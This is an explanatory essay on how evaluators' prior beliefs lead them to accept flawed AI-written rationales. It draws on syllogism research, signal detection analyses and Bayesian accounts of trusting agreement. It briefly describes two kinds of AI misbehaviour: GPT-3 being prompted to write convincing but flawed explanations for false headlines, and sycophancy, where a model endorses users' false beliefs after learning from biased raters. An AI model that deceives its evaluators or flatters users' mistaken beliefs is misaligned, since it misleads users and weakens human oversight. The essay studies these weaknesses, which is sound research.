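# How evaluators' prior beliefs make them accept flawed AI reasoning

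## What does it mean for a prior belief to make a flawed AI rationale more acceptable?

People who use or train AI systems often have to judge AI-written reasoning, and they usually already have a view on the question. Psychologists have long reported that people accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, and look harder for faults when they do not. If this also holds for AI-written arguments, human checking is weakest where the AI system and the checker share a mistake.

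For an experiment reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-3 to explain why a false headline was true. The headline claimed that Planned Parenthood (an American provider of abortion and other reproductive health care) had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 wrote that the organisation had announced a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". Even if the tour was real, a tour under another name does not show that anyone announced an Abort-a-Palooza. An evaluator who already thinks Planned Parenthood stages such stunts might find that the bus tour fits and accept the explanation. Another who suspects the headline is a smear might reread the explanation and notice that it never mentions the event in the headline.

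Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) observed something close to these two invented readers in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*. They gave liberals and conservatives political arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Each group was better at spotting flawed arguments for the other side's conclusions. The researchers wrote the arguments themselves, so the result shows how people judge reasoning in general. Whether people judge AI-written reasoning the same way has to be tested separately.

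### Evaluators, rationales and flaws

An evaluator is a person (or sometimes another AI system) who decides whether an AI output is right or good. Some of these decisions determine what happens to a patient. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) explains that in pathology, software will likely make recommendations and a medical expert will make the final decision. Other decisions are used to train later AI systems. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes workflows in which an AI system proposes labels for thousands of documents, people correct the labels, and later systems are trained on the corrected set, including any errors the people missed. A rater is an evaluator whose choices become training data. Preference data are records of which of two or more responses a rater preferred. Developers commonly use them to train a reward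 model, which scores responses to guide the AI system's training.

A rationale is the set of reasons an AI system gives for its answer, whether or not those reasons produced the answer. It is flawed if it has a false premise or an invalid step, even if its conclusion is true. Danry and colleagues distinguished false premises from invalid steps when they prepared their material. One headline said that the television channel Newsmax planned to expand to exploit support for Donald Trump. GPT-3's explanation had two premises, that Newsmax had been a vocal supporter of Trump and that it had hired his former campaign manager. Even if both premises and the headline were true, the rationale would be flawed, because neither premise is about plans to expand.

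Accepting a rationale is different from accepting its conclusion. Someone who thinks "the reasons are poor, but the answer is right anyway" has not made the error at issue here. Researchers differ in which kind of acceptance they measure. Gampa and colleagues asked whether the conclusion followed, assuming the premises were true. Danry and colleagues asked how true the headline seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after the AI's verdict. Only the first question directly measures how people judge the reasoning.

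### Three kinds of prior belief

A prior belief is what the evaluator thinks before seeing the AI's output. A conclusion is congruent if it matches this belief and incongruent if it goes against it. Researchers have used "prior" to mean three different things.

One kind of prior belief is a view about the subject that the evaluator held long before the task. Gampa and colleagues had participants place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and treated a conclusion such as "marijuana should be illegal" as congruent with conservatives' beliefs. This measure is easy to collect but somewhat crude, since a particular conservative may want marijuana to be legal.

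Another kind of prior belief is a preliminary judgment on the case at hand. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, and then do so again two weeks later while seeing an AI system's estimate. Congruence here is a matter of degree, because the AI's estimate can be close to the expert's own or far from it. The researchers were mainly interested in what they call false confirmation, where the expert starts with an error and the AI repeats it.

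The remaining kind of prior is the belief that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied it with 106 freelancers, who answered questions on surgery, two branches of law and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first used a slider to show how probable they thought each of two answers was. They then saw the answer given by the language model GPT-4, after being told that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This is a form of open consultancy, in which the AI picks the answer it will argue for and the evaluator judges it. The slider records the preliminary judgment as a probability, which is the best form for it because a person at 51% and a person at 95% lean towards the same answer, but only the second has much of a belief for the AI to confirm. Few laypeople have strong beliefs about Lojban grammar,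 though, so for many questions trust in GPT-4 was probably the only substantial prior.

Trust in the AI favours whatever conclusion the AI reaches, whereas a standing belief or preliminary judgment about the subject favours one particular conclusion, which the AI may not reach. For a trusting evaluator, every output is therefore congruent with that trust. Trust can also conflict with the evaluator's own judgment, as when a doctor who thinks highly of a diagnostic system sees it contradict her diagnosis. Below, "congruent" refers only to agreement with the evaluator's view of the answer, not to trust in the AI.

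### Measuring the effect

A rationale can be sound or flawed, and its conclusion can be congruent or incongruent with the evaluator's prior beliefs, which gives four combinations. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used the same design in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, crossing the validity of arguments with the believability of their conclusions. The table below gives invented figures for the share of rationales that evaluators accept in each combination.

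| Invented acceptance rates | Congruent conclusion | Incongruent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rationale | 90% | 75% |
| Flawed rationale | 60% | 20% |

The effect of prior belief on the acceptance of flawed rationales is the difference along the bottom row:

effect = (acceptance of flawed congruent rationales) − (acceptance of flawed incongruent rationales)

With these figures it is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. The flaws in the two cells have to be equally hard to find, or the difference may arise only because one set of mistakes was more obvious. Gampa and colleagues solved this problem by giving the same arguments to both political camps, so each argument was congruent with one group's beliefs and incongruent with the other's.

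The top row is still needed for comparison. In the invented table, belief also moves the acceptance of sound rationales, by 15 points. If both rows had moved by the same amount, the natural reading would be that evaluators are generally readier to accept conclusions they like, but see flaws about as well as ever. The first study by Gampa and colleagues, with 924 participants and 16 arguments, fits this reading. Belief shifted the acceptance of sound and unsound arguments alike, and the statistical term for a difference between the two had an odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference. The invented table does show a difference in odds, since congruence multiplies the odds of acceptance by three for sound rationales and by six for flawed ones. Other research on formal arguments has found the unequal pattern, and *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* describes the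 bias as more pronounced on invalid problems than on valid ones. A 40-point gap is bad news for anyone relying on the evaluator under either reading, since flawed rationales get through, but the remedy may differ.

The right remedy also depends on how much of the gap comes from agreement making evaluators more lenient and how much from disagreement making them check more carefully. Suppose that evaluators with no opinion on the conclusion accept 55% of the same flawed rationales. Then agreement has added only 5 points of leniency, and most of the gap comes from the more careful checking. If the neutral figure were 25%, nearly all of the gap would come from leniency. The gap is the same size in both cases, so the obvious way to tell them apart is to include a neutral group.

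Much of the research on AI advice varies only whether the AI agrees with the person. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then accepted a mock AI recommendation more often when it matched their own. This comparison combines the table's two rows, sound and flawed rationales. If 80% of the rationales in the invented table are sound, evaluators accept 84% of congruent ones (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60) and 64% of incongruent ones (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 20). But another group might accept 95% of sound congruent rationales, 70% of sound incongruent ones, and 40% of flawed ones whatever the conclusion. Their totals would also be 84% and 64%, even though their beliefs had no effect on how often they accepted flawed rationales.

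Evaluators who know their subject may also accept congruent rationales more often without being biased, because an AI answer that agrees with a competent person is more likely to be right than one that disagrees. Suppose evaluators ignore whether they like the conclusion, and accept 90% of sound rationales and 40% of flawed ones. If 90% of congruent rationales are sound but only 50% of incongruent ones are, these evaluators accept 85% of the congruent rationales and 65% of the incongruent ones. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the higher share of sound rationales in the congruent group.

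Varying only soundness also fails, because it averages over readers who find a conclusion congruent and readers who don't. If half the readers find each conclusion congruent, the invented table gives an average acceptance of 40% for flawed rationales, which evaluators with no belief effect could also produce. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) deliberately removed congruence by using fairly neutral topics, so that politics would not interfere. In the study, 505 people rated the logic of news comments with and without fallacies, and the comments were labelled as written by a human or by AI. Fallacious comments averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for logical accuracy under the human label and about 2.5 under the AI label, while the label made little difference to ratings of comments without a fallacy. The study provides good evidence about labels, but it doesn't measure the effect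 of prior belief.

Some experiments record both agreement and correctness but measure overtrust only when the AI disagrees with the participant. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counts overtrust as switching from one's own first choice to a wrong AI suggestion. Participants with experience of AI did so in 32.3% of such cases, and those without it in 40.2%. When the AI repeats a participant's own mistake, there is no switch to count, so this measure misses the cases where agreement might do the most harm.

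### Neighbouring biases

Several named biases overlap with this effect, and writers on human oversight of AI do not always keep them apart.

Confirmation bias is the broadest of the relevant concepts. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs, expectations or a current hypothesis. People can show this bias even when they have no emotional stake in the belief being true. In a well-known task, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to discover the rule behind them. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test only further runs of even numbers. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", every test comes back positive and they never learn that their guess was too narrow.

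Belief bias is narrower and closest to the effect measured above. It is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. Gampa and colleagues illustrate it with an argument from earlier research: anything made from plants is good for you, cigarettes are made from plants, so cigarettes are good for you. The conclusion follows from the premises, but many people say it does not. They are far more likely to say it follows when "salads" replaces "cigarettes". *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* describes one proposed mechanism, selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and engage with the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable.

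Automation bias means giving an output too much weight because a machine produced it, and people can show it without having any opinion about the answer. Beck and colleagues showed annotators tables of companies' greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and planted errors such as a value from the wrong year. Hardly anyone has a prior belief about a particular firm's emissions in 2020, yet people who were favourable to AI let more of the errors stand than sceptics did, though the researchers had measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the 2,784 annotators. Automation bias is harder to distinguish from confirmation bias when the prior belief is about the machine itself. Recchia and colleagues found that participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They call this confirmation bias because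 the participants' prior belief was that the model was probably correct, but it could reasonably be called automation bias too.

Anchoring is the pull of an initial suggestion on a later estimate. For example, a pathologist who would have estimated 40% tumour cells on a slide might settle on 55% if she sees a figure of 70% first. This can happen even if she didn't already believe the figure or trust its source.

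Sycophancy, unlike all of these, is a fault in the model, a tendency to endorse a user's false or unsupported beliefs. For example, a user writes that he is sure the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model agrees. Evaluators' biases may help cause sycophancy. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) warns that if annotators systematically favour responses in line with commonly held opinions, the model learns to mimic them. But the rater who compares the responses may not be the user who wrote the prompt, and may not share that user's belief. A rater's preference for the response that matches the rater's own belief is called self-agreement, and it would lead a rater who knows the Wall is not visible from the Moon to mark the sycophantic answer down. When the same person writes the prompt and chooses between the responses, which is called author-coupled labelling, self-agreement rewards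 the model for telling its user what he already thinks.

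## Why do people check an argument less when they already believe its conclusion?

Psychologists agree that people accept more arguments when the conclusions are believable, but disagree about whether people check those arguments less or check them just as well and apply a lower standard for accepting them. Most of the evidence comes from syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, because researchers can use logic to determine whether the conclusion follows.

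### The cigarette syllogisms

Evans and colleagues gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic four passages written like newspaper articles. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed if everything in the passage was true. The table shows the four kinds of argument for one topic, smoking (with "cheap" in place of "inexpensive"), and the percentage of students who accepted each kind, across all topics, in three experiments.

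| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
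| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the valid, believable argument, no cigarettes are cheap but some addictive things are, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The invalid, believable argument has the same true conclusion, but its premises don't establish it. They could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, which would make the conclusion false. In the first experiment, 22 of the 24 students accepted this kind of argument, the same number that accepted the valid kind.

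In all three experiments, a believable conclusion raised acceptance more for invalid arguments than for valid ones. The increases were 84 percentage points for invalid arguments and 46 for valid ones in the first experiment, 53 and 24 in the second, which had 64 students, and 61 and 38 in the third, which had 32. In the third experiment, the interaction between belief and validity just missed statistical significance.

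The later experiments also ruled out some mundane explanations. In the second experiment, a group who saw only the premises, without the newspaper prose, showed the same pattern, so the prose hadn't caused it by distracting students from the premises. In the third, the instructions told students twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. They still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so confusion about whether to judge logic or truth doesn't explain the pattern either.

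### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is selective scrutiny, which means that people examine an argument's premises only when they doubt its conclusion. A student reads the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes", thinks of heroin, and accepts the argument without considering the premises about price. The same student is surprised by "some cigarettes are not addictive" and goes back to the premises to see how anyone could have reached that conclusion.

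At least some students checked arguments whose conclusions they already believed. In two of the three experiments, students accepted more valid than invalid arguments for believable conclusions, by 20 and 24 percentage points. In the first experiment, they accepted 92% of both, as we would expect if they hadn't checked the arguments.

Evans and colleagues also analyzed recordings of 48 students thinking aloud. If scrutiny were selective, students would have ignored the premises more often when they believed the conclusion. They did, but only slightly. Of the recordings for believable conclusions, 43% mentioned the conclusion and neither premise, compared with 38% for unbelievable ones. The researchers judged this difference too small to account for the pattern in the answers. The recordings are a rough guide, because people can read a premise without mentioning it.

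Another explanation is that people always do some checking but stop sooner when they like the result. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, describe a version called mental-model theory. The reader first imagines a situation that fits the premises. For the invalid, believable argument, this might be a pile of cheap, harmless cigarettes next to some expensive heroin. The conclusion is true in this situation, and a reader who finds it believable stops there. A reader who finds the conclusion unbelievable tries to imagine another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false.

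This would explain why belief matters so much for invalid arguments, since only they have counterexamples to miss. It explains less well why students rejected between 38% and 54% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A valid argument has no counterexample to find, so a careful reader should end up accepting it, however long they search. Some students may have made mistakes in the search or given up, but the theory would then need an extra step to explain why they rejected the argument.

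According to the third explanation, misinterpreted necessity, people first check whether the premises settle the matter, and go by the conclusion's plausibility only when they are unsure because it is possible but not certain. In *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning* (Quayle and Ball, 1997), participants were less confident of their answers to invalid problems than to valid ones, whether or not the conclusions were believable, as one would expect if people get stuck on invalid problems. But belief also changed the acceptance of valid arguments by at least 24 points in all three Plymouth experiments, even though the premises of a valid argument do settle the matter.

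Evans and colleagues preferred this explanation to selective scrutiny, but they could not rule out a fault in their materials. People had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle. The believable conclusions may therefore have influenced people towards accepting more strongly than the unbelievable ones influenced them towards rejecting.

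Response times also count against a simple accept-first account. Robison and Unsworth (2016) found in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability pointed to different answers. Someone who accepted a believable conclusion without looking at the logic would have no conflict to slow them down. Based on how long people inspect the parts of a problem, *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* proposes that people process logic and belief in parallel and then need time to resolve any disagreement.

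The average may also combine answers reached in different ways. *When fast logic meets slow belief* raises the possibility that some answers come from a strategy based on validity and others from one based on belief. However, the Plymouth students do not seem to have divided neatly into those who relied on logic and those who relied on belief. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. So a student's answer to one problem barely predicted their answer to the other.

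### Worse detection or a lower bar?

All three explanations assume that belief affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. But belief might instead make people more willing to call an argument valid, without changing that ability. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study memory and perception, is one way to separate these two effects.

Suppose each argument leaves the reader with an impression of how well the conclusion follows. Valid arguments make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader says "valid" whenever the impression is above some bar. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by valid and invalid arguments, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the height of the bar above or below the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means a lenient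 reader, and a positive c a strict one. If the impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, both can be worked out from two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(acceptance of valid arguments) − z(acceptance of invalid arguments)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of valid arguments) + z(acceptance of invalid arguments)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.92) is about 1.41. For the unbelievable conclusions in the first Plymouth experiment, z(0.46) is −0.10 and z(0.08) is −1.41, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.75. For the believable conclusions both rates are 92%, so d′ is zero and c is −1.41. The same sums for all three experiments give:

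| Plymouth experiment | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable | c, believable | c, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.30 | −1.41 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.43 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.63 | −0.89 | 0.74 |

At face value, belief both lowered the bar and made people worse at detecting flaws. The zero in the first row deserves little weight, because with 24 students one more "yes" to a valid argument would have raised it to about 0.35. All the rows also pool the answers of different people, which can make sensitivity look lower than it is. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people who both have a sensitivity of 1, one with a high bar and one with a low bar. Their pooled answers give a sensitivity of only 0.76. If people's bars vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling alone could produce a difference like the one in the table.

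Much of the older research compared percentages instead of calculating d′, and took a smaller gap between the acceptance rates of valid and invalid arguments as a sign of worse reasoning. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, challenged this practice. For example, a reader whose sensitivity is always 1 accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones when the bar is at the midpoint, a gap of 38 points. If the bar drops by one standard deviation, the figures become 93% and 69%, a gap of 24 points. The reader is just as good at telling the arguments apart, but the gap shrinks because acceptance of valid arguments can't rise much as it nears 100%.

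*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014), a later article by two of the same researchers, reports acceptance rates from one of the 2010 experiments. Participants accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. By the formulas above, sensitivity is fairly close in the two conditions, at 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones, while the criterion moves from −0.68 to 0. The loss of accuracy looks substantial if it is measured instead by the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is 25 points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones.

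Dube and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. These ratings make it possible to calculate how often people accept valid arguments and how often they accept invalid ones under progressively looser standards, starting with one that counts only the most confident "valid" answers. Plotted against each other, the pairs of rates form a curve. If people were better at telling valid from invalid arguments in one set, that set would fall on a higher curve, whereas a looser standard would move the points along the same curve. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on roughly the same curve, so the researchers concluded that belief changes only the standard people apply.

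Another of their experiments suggests how much a lower standard for accepting conclusions can affect accuracy, even when belief plays no part. The problems were abstract, so no conclusion was believable or unbelievable. The researchers told one group that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another group that only 15% were, although half were valid in both groups. Participants were right 74% of the time when this false expectation favoured the correct answer and 44% when it favoured the wrong one. The corresponding figures for believability were 77% and 54%. Telling an evaluator that an AI system is usually right may well have a similar effect.

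Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that belief bias was more than a shift in the bar for accepting an argument. They reanalysed the data and argued that when people simply answered "valid" or "invalid", the rates at which they accepted valid and invalid arguments were related by a straight line, not a curve. They also pointed out that the results would be ambiguous even if the curves for believable and unbelievable conclusions coincided. As Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) explain in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, a believable conclusion might make every argument for it seem stronger, valid or not. If valid and invalid arguments gain equally, the reader still tells them apart as well as before, and the results look the same as if the bar had dropped.

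To separate these possibilities, Stephens and colleagues ran one experiment in which 38 students saw both believable and unbelievable conclusions, and another in which 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments merely seemed stronger, students who saw only those would adjust their standard for accepting an argument to match, and the difference between the groups would disappear. Instead, the believable group accepted 58% of invalid arguments and the unbelievable group 34%. The researchers concluded that people lower their standard when a conclusion is believable, and they repeated the claim in the title of a later paper, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019).

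The test works only if people adjust their standard for accepting an argument to the set they are shown. Someone with a fixed idea of what a good argument feels like would accept more believable arguments under either theory. The finding that sensitivity did not change also depends partly on the confidence ratings and the model the researchers fitted to them. Applying the simple formulas to the two groups' acceptance rates gives a sensitivity of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones.

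The largest test so far is a meta-analysis by Trippas, Kellen, Dube and colleagues. They collected individual answers from 22 studies with 993 participants, and allowed for differences between people and between problems instead of pooling all the answers. Average sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with widely overlapping intervals. The data favoured essentially no difference in sensitivity over some difference by about 7 to 1.

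However, an average of zero can come from two groups moving in opposite directions. The same researchers reanalyzed data from 182 participants in one of the studies who had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers. One question asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. Many people say 5 days, but the answer is 100, because each worker takes 100 days to make one widget. Among the 111 participants who got at least one question right, sensitivity was 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. Among the 71 who got none right, it was 0.49 and 0.55. So the people who reasoned better overall were the ones whose reasoning got noticeably worse when they believed the conclusion. This comes from a single study and a rough split of the participants, but earlier work by some of the same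 researchers pointed the same way. Rotello and Heit report that the earlier work found an effect on accuracy only under certain conditions, such as higher ability, complex problems and unlimited time.

A lowered bar for accepting arguments is the easier problem for someone overseeing evaluators, because the evaluator can still partly tell which arguments are weaker. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.65, about the average in the meta-analysis, who accepts 90% of sound arguments will also accept about 74% of flawed ones. If the evaluator becomes strict enough to accept only 70% of sound arguments, they will accept about 45% of flawed ones. The stricter standard therefore catches many more flawed arguments, but it also rejects three times as many sound ones.

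Lost sensitivity is harder to make up for. Suppose the better reasoners in the reanalysis adjust how strict they are so that they accept 90% of sound arguments, whether or not they believe the conclusion. With the sensitivities above, they would accept about 46% of flawed arguments for conclusions they disbelieve and about 64% for conclusions they believe. Being stricter would lower the second figure, but they would also reject more sound arguments. To avoid that tradeoff, they would have to find flaws they currently miss. Advice to be stricter may therefore be least adequate for skilled evaluators.

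### Evidence about the world

Experiments with syllogisms leave out much of what evaluators do. Participants have to accept the premises, and few care about the conclusions, such as whether all addictive things are cigarettes. People assessing evidence about the world can also question the facts and the methods, and they may badly want one side to be right.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students who supported or opposed capital punishment to read descriptions of two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, and they criticised the methods of the other. The researchers varied which study used which method, so the difference couldn't come from one method being better. Evans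 and colleagues saw a direct analogy with selective scrutiny. But a low rating doesn't show that a student examined the study more closely, because someone who is sure the conclusion is wrong can dismiss a study in five seconds. The next section discusses whether that is always unreasonable.

Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, measured checking directly. They had students test their own saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some students believed that no change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. This is selective scrutiny, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of expecting a result from the effect of wanting it, because a healthy student probably doesn't expect a deficiency and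 certainly doesn't want one.

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) asked people to judge arguments about issues such as the death penalty, which is closer to what an evaluator of reasoning does. People spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs, had more thoughts about them, especially objections, and rated them as weaker. The extra time is good evidence that people checked these arguments more. It is less clear that the checking made them better at telling good arguments from bad ones, since people can also spend that time inventing poor objections.

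Trouche and colleagues (2016) studied this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Later they saw other people's answers and arguments and decided whether to change their minds. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's, and a different answer as the participant's. Many didn't notice. More than half of those who were fooled rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier, and they did so more often when it supported a wrong answer. So they could see the flaw, or at least sense it, once they thought the conclusion was someone else's, and thinking of it as their own had kept them from looking.

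Of Lord and colleagues' claims, attitude polarization has held up least well. Their students reported that reading the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They randomly assigned people to different evidence and compared their opinions afterwards, whereas the original study relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. They found no sign that evidence against people's views made them hold those views more strongly. This does not contradict the finding that people rate unwelcome evidence more harshly, because a person can criticize a study's methods and still be somewhat persuaded by it.

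## When is it reasonable to trust reasoning more because it agrees with you?

In Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), a friend reports seeing a coyote near Berkeley, and the writer believes her because he knows coyotes live in the hills there. If she reported a polar bear, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. Her eyesight and honesty are the same in both cases, but few people would call his doubt a bias. Someone who takes five seconds to dismiss a study with an incredible conclusion may be reasoning the same way.

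### The case for trusting agreement

Agreement with an evaluator is evidence that a source is reliable if the evaluator's beliefs are right more often than chance and the source's mistakes are independent of the evaluator's. A reliable source will then agree with the evaluator more often than an unreliable one, because it is right more often.

Suppose an evaluator gives a claim a probability of 0.8. An AI system then labels the claim true or false. She thinks the system is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or unreliable (right 50% of the time). The table shows what she should expect over 1,000 claims like this one.

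| | AI agrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI, evaluator right | 360 | 40 |
| Reliable AI, evaluator wrong | 10 | 90 |
| Unreliable AI, evaluator right | 200 | 200 |
| Unreliable AI, evaluator wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 620 | 380 |

The AI agrees with her in 620 cases and is reliable in 370 of them, so agreement should raise her probability that the AI is reliable from 0.50 to about 0.60. Disagreement should lower it to about 0.34 (130 out of 380). Her probability that the claim is true should become about 0.90 if the AI agrees (560 out of 620) and about 0.63 if it disagrees (240 out of 380). These figures follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

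The size of the change depends on how sure she was. If she had started at 0.5, agreement would have given her no evidence about the AI's reliability. If she had started at 0.95, agreement would have raised the probability that it is reliable to 0.63, and disagreement would have lowered it to 0.22.

Scientists seem to judge research in roughly this way. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) ran an experiment with advanced graduate students and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Ersby (2013), a blogger, identifies the controversy as the one over extrasensory perception. Both groups judged research reports to be better when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the effect also depended on how strong those beliefs were, as expected if they reasoned like the evaluator above.

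But the two sides can't both have been right about extrasensory perception. If the evaluator in the example is right about only 300 of the 1,000 claims, a reliable AI agrees with her 34% of the time and an unreliable one agrees 50% of the time. Agreement is then evidence that the AI is unreliable, but she will still count it in the AI's favor. She can't discover this mistake from the calculation, because it starts from her own figure of 0.8.

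Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, extended the defence to people whose beliefs move further apart after they see the same evidence. One of their examples uses the conflicting studies on the death penalty that Lord, Ross and Lepper showed their students. Alice thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the death penalty deters crime, and a 0.8 probability that most experts believe it doesn't. She also assumes that studies usually reach the correct result if the experts are right, but are no better than coin flips if the experts are wrong, because researchers' biases then distort them. With the paper's numbers, two studies conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. Alice therefore takes the conflict as evidence that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks they probably reject deterrence, her belief in it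 rises to about 0.88. Bob, who starts with the opposite beliefs, falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

For Alice and Bob to move apart, they had to disagree about deterrence and also about something else that affected what the studies would find, in this case expert opinion. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the students reasoned like this, only that the results don't rule it out. When they assigned random probabilities to three networks of this general kind, between about 5% and 12% of trials produced the same sort of divergence, so it is not extremely rare, but it shouldn't be assumed whenever people disagree.

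### Counting a belief twice

The evaluator in the worked example can easily go wrong at the last step. The AI's agreement raises her estimate of its reliability to 0.60. If she then uses that estimate to weigh the same opinion, she will expect the AI to be right about 74% of the time instead of 70%, and her belief in the claim will rise to about 0.92 instead of the correct 0.90. She will have counted her prior belief twice, first as a reason to trust the AI and again when the more trusted AI supports that belief.

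The economists Hsiaw and Cheng study this mistake in people's attitudes to experts in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*. They call it pre-screening, in which people first use what an expert says to judge the expert's credibility, then use the same statement to decide what is true. They argue that this explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts to believe.

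The error is two percentage points when the AI agrees with the evaluator, but it is larger when the AI disagrees. The evaluator first lowers her estimate of the AI's reliability to 0.34, then uses that lower estimate to discount its objection. Her belief in the claim falls only to about 0.70, when it should fall to 0.63. An evaluator who double-counts is therefore especially hard to correct, because each objection also lowers her trust in whoever makes it.

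### When the AI shares the evaluator's mistakes

Agreement supports a belief only if the AI agrees more often when the belief is true than when it is false. In the table, the AI agreed in 70% of the cases where the evaluator was right (560 out of 800) and 30% of the cases where she was wrong (60 out of 200). But an AI and an evaluator may have learned the same misconceptions from similar books and websites. If the AI repeated 140 of her 200 mistakes instead of 60, it would agree with her 70% of the time whether she was right or wrong. Her confidence should then stay at 0.8 when the AI agrees with her.

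In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) tested how people handle agreement when errors are independent and when they are not. Participants briefly saw two boxes of dots, judged which contained more, and gave their confidence. They then heard advice and could revise their answer. The researchers kept the task hard enough that people were right about 70% of the time. The advisors were virtual people with photographs, not AI systems. Lu and Yin have studied a similar question with machine-learning models.

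In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors' errors were independent of the participants'. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no such feedback on individual answers. Even without feedback, people were influenced more by the accurate advisors. The cue they had to work with was weak. If a participant is right with probability *a* and an independent advisor with probability *b*, they agree with probability

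agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

because they can be right together or wrong together. For a participant who is right 70% of the time, the better advisors agree on 62% of trials and the worse ones on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy has shrunk to 8 points of agreement.

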